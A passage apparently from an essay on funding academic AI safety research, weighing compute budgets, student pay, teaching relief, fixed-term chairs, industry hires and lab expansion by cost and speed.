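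Computing may be the easiest thing to improve. MATS, Astra and Anthropic all budget around $15,000 a month for each technical fellow's computing. That is $180,000 a year, far more than the $100,000 assumed here for everything a PhD student needs. Giving nine students the same computing budget all year would cost $1.6 million. Giving it to each of them for only the three months of their main experiments would cost about $400,000.

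Doctoral students could also earn more elsewhere. MIT pays those on fellowships $4,397 a month in 2026–27, while MATS pays $6,400 and Anthropic nearly $17,000. A donor can't match Anthropic, but raising a student's pay to the top of MIT's range, 15% above the standard rate, costs only about $7,900 more a year. That might persuade a few people to stay and finish their doctorates.

Teaching relief buys the professor's own time. If a course takes 150 hours to teach, cancelling it frees enough time to give nearly six more students Gleave's minimum supervision. But if the course is about AI safety, the donor would be giving up a class of perhaps 80 students so that the professor could supervise six. It makes more sense to release a safety professor from an unrelated course that someone else can teach.

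### Shortening the wait for a new post

A donor who still wants a new post can choose a design that produces research sooner.

A fixed-term chair costs less than an endowment and lets the donor spend the money while it is most likely to matter. At $260,000 a year, a professor would cost $1.3 million over five years. But a five-year chair for an outside hire would end before its first students finished six-year PhDs, and good candidates may not leave a permanent job for it. A fixed-term chair suits a sitting professor better, as at Toronto's Schwartz Reisman Institute, because the students keep their supervisor when the chair ends. An outside hire on a fixed term could concentrate on postdocs and master's students. Either way, the donor gives up the decades of teaching and hiring votes that a new permanent post can provide.

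Hiring an experienced researcher from a company removes a different delay, because someone who has already led projects could advise postdocs and enrolled students from the first term, while a new assistant professor would still be learning to run a lab. The university would have to pay more or find someone willing to take a large pay cut. The researcher would also lose touch with work that outsiders can't do. MATS's interviewees said nobody outside the leading companies can study how to build safety measures into a product without making it worse at other tasks. Some company teams said AI had "completely changed" how they work in three years, so what the new professor knows about industry could soon be out of date.

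Enlarging an existing lab is faster than either, since it needs no faculty search. It also makes more of the field's training depend on one person, who may leave for a company. Doubling a lab from nine students to 18 would raise Gleave's minimum meeting time from 234 hours a year to 468, about a quarter of a full-time job, not counting teaching or reading drafts. Postdocs could take over some of the meetings, but students would then spend less time with the professor they came to work with. The department also gains no new course or additional vote on hiring.

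Some donors could combine a new post with the fellowships by funding PhD places for people who have already completed a fellowship. Gleave notes that spending a year or two on other people's projects first can let a student start a PhD with more independence. Such students could begin useful research almost as soon as the professor arrived, though they would still take years to graduate. The donor could claim little credit for recruiting them, because they had already chosen AI safety, so the gift's value would have to come from making them better at it.
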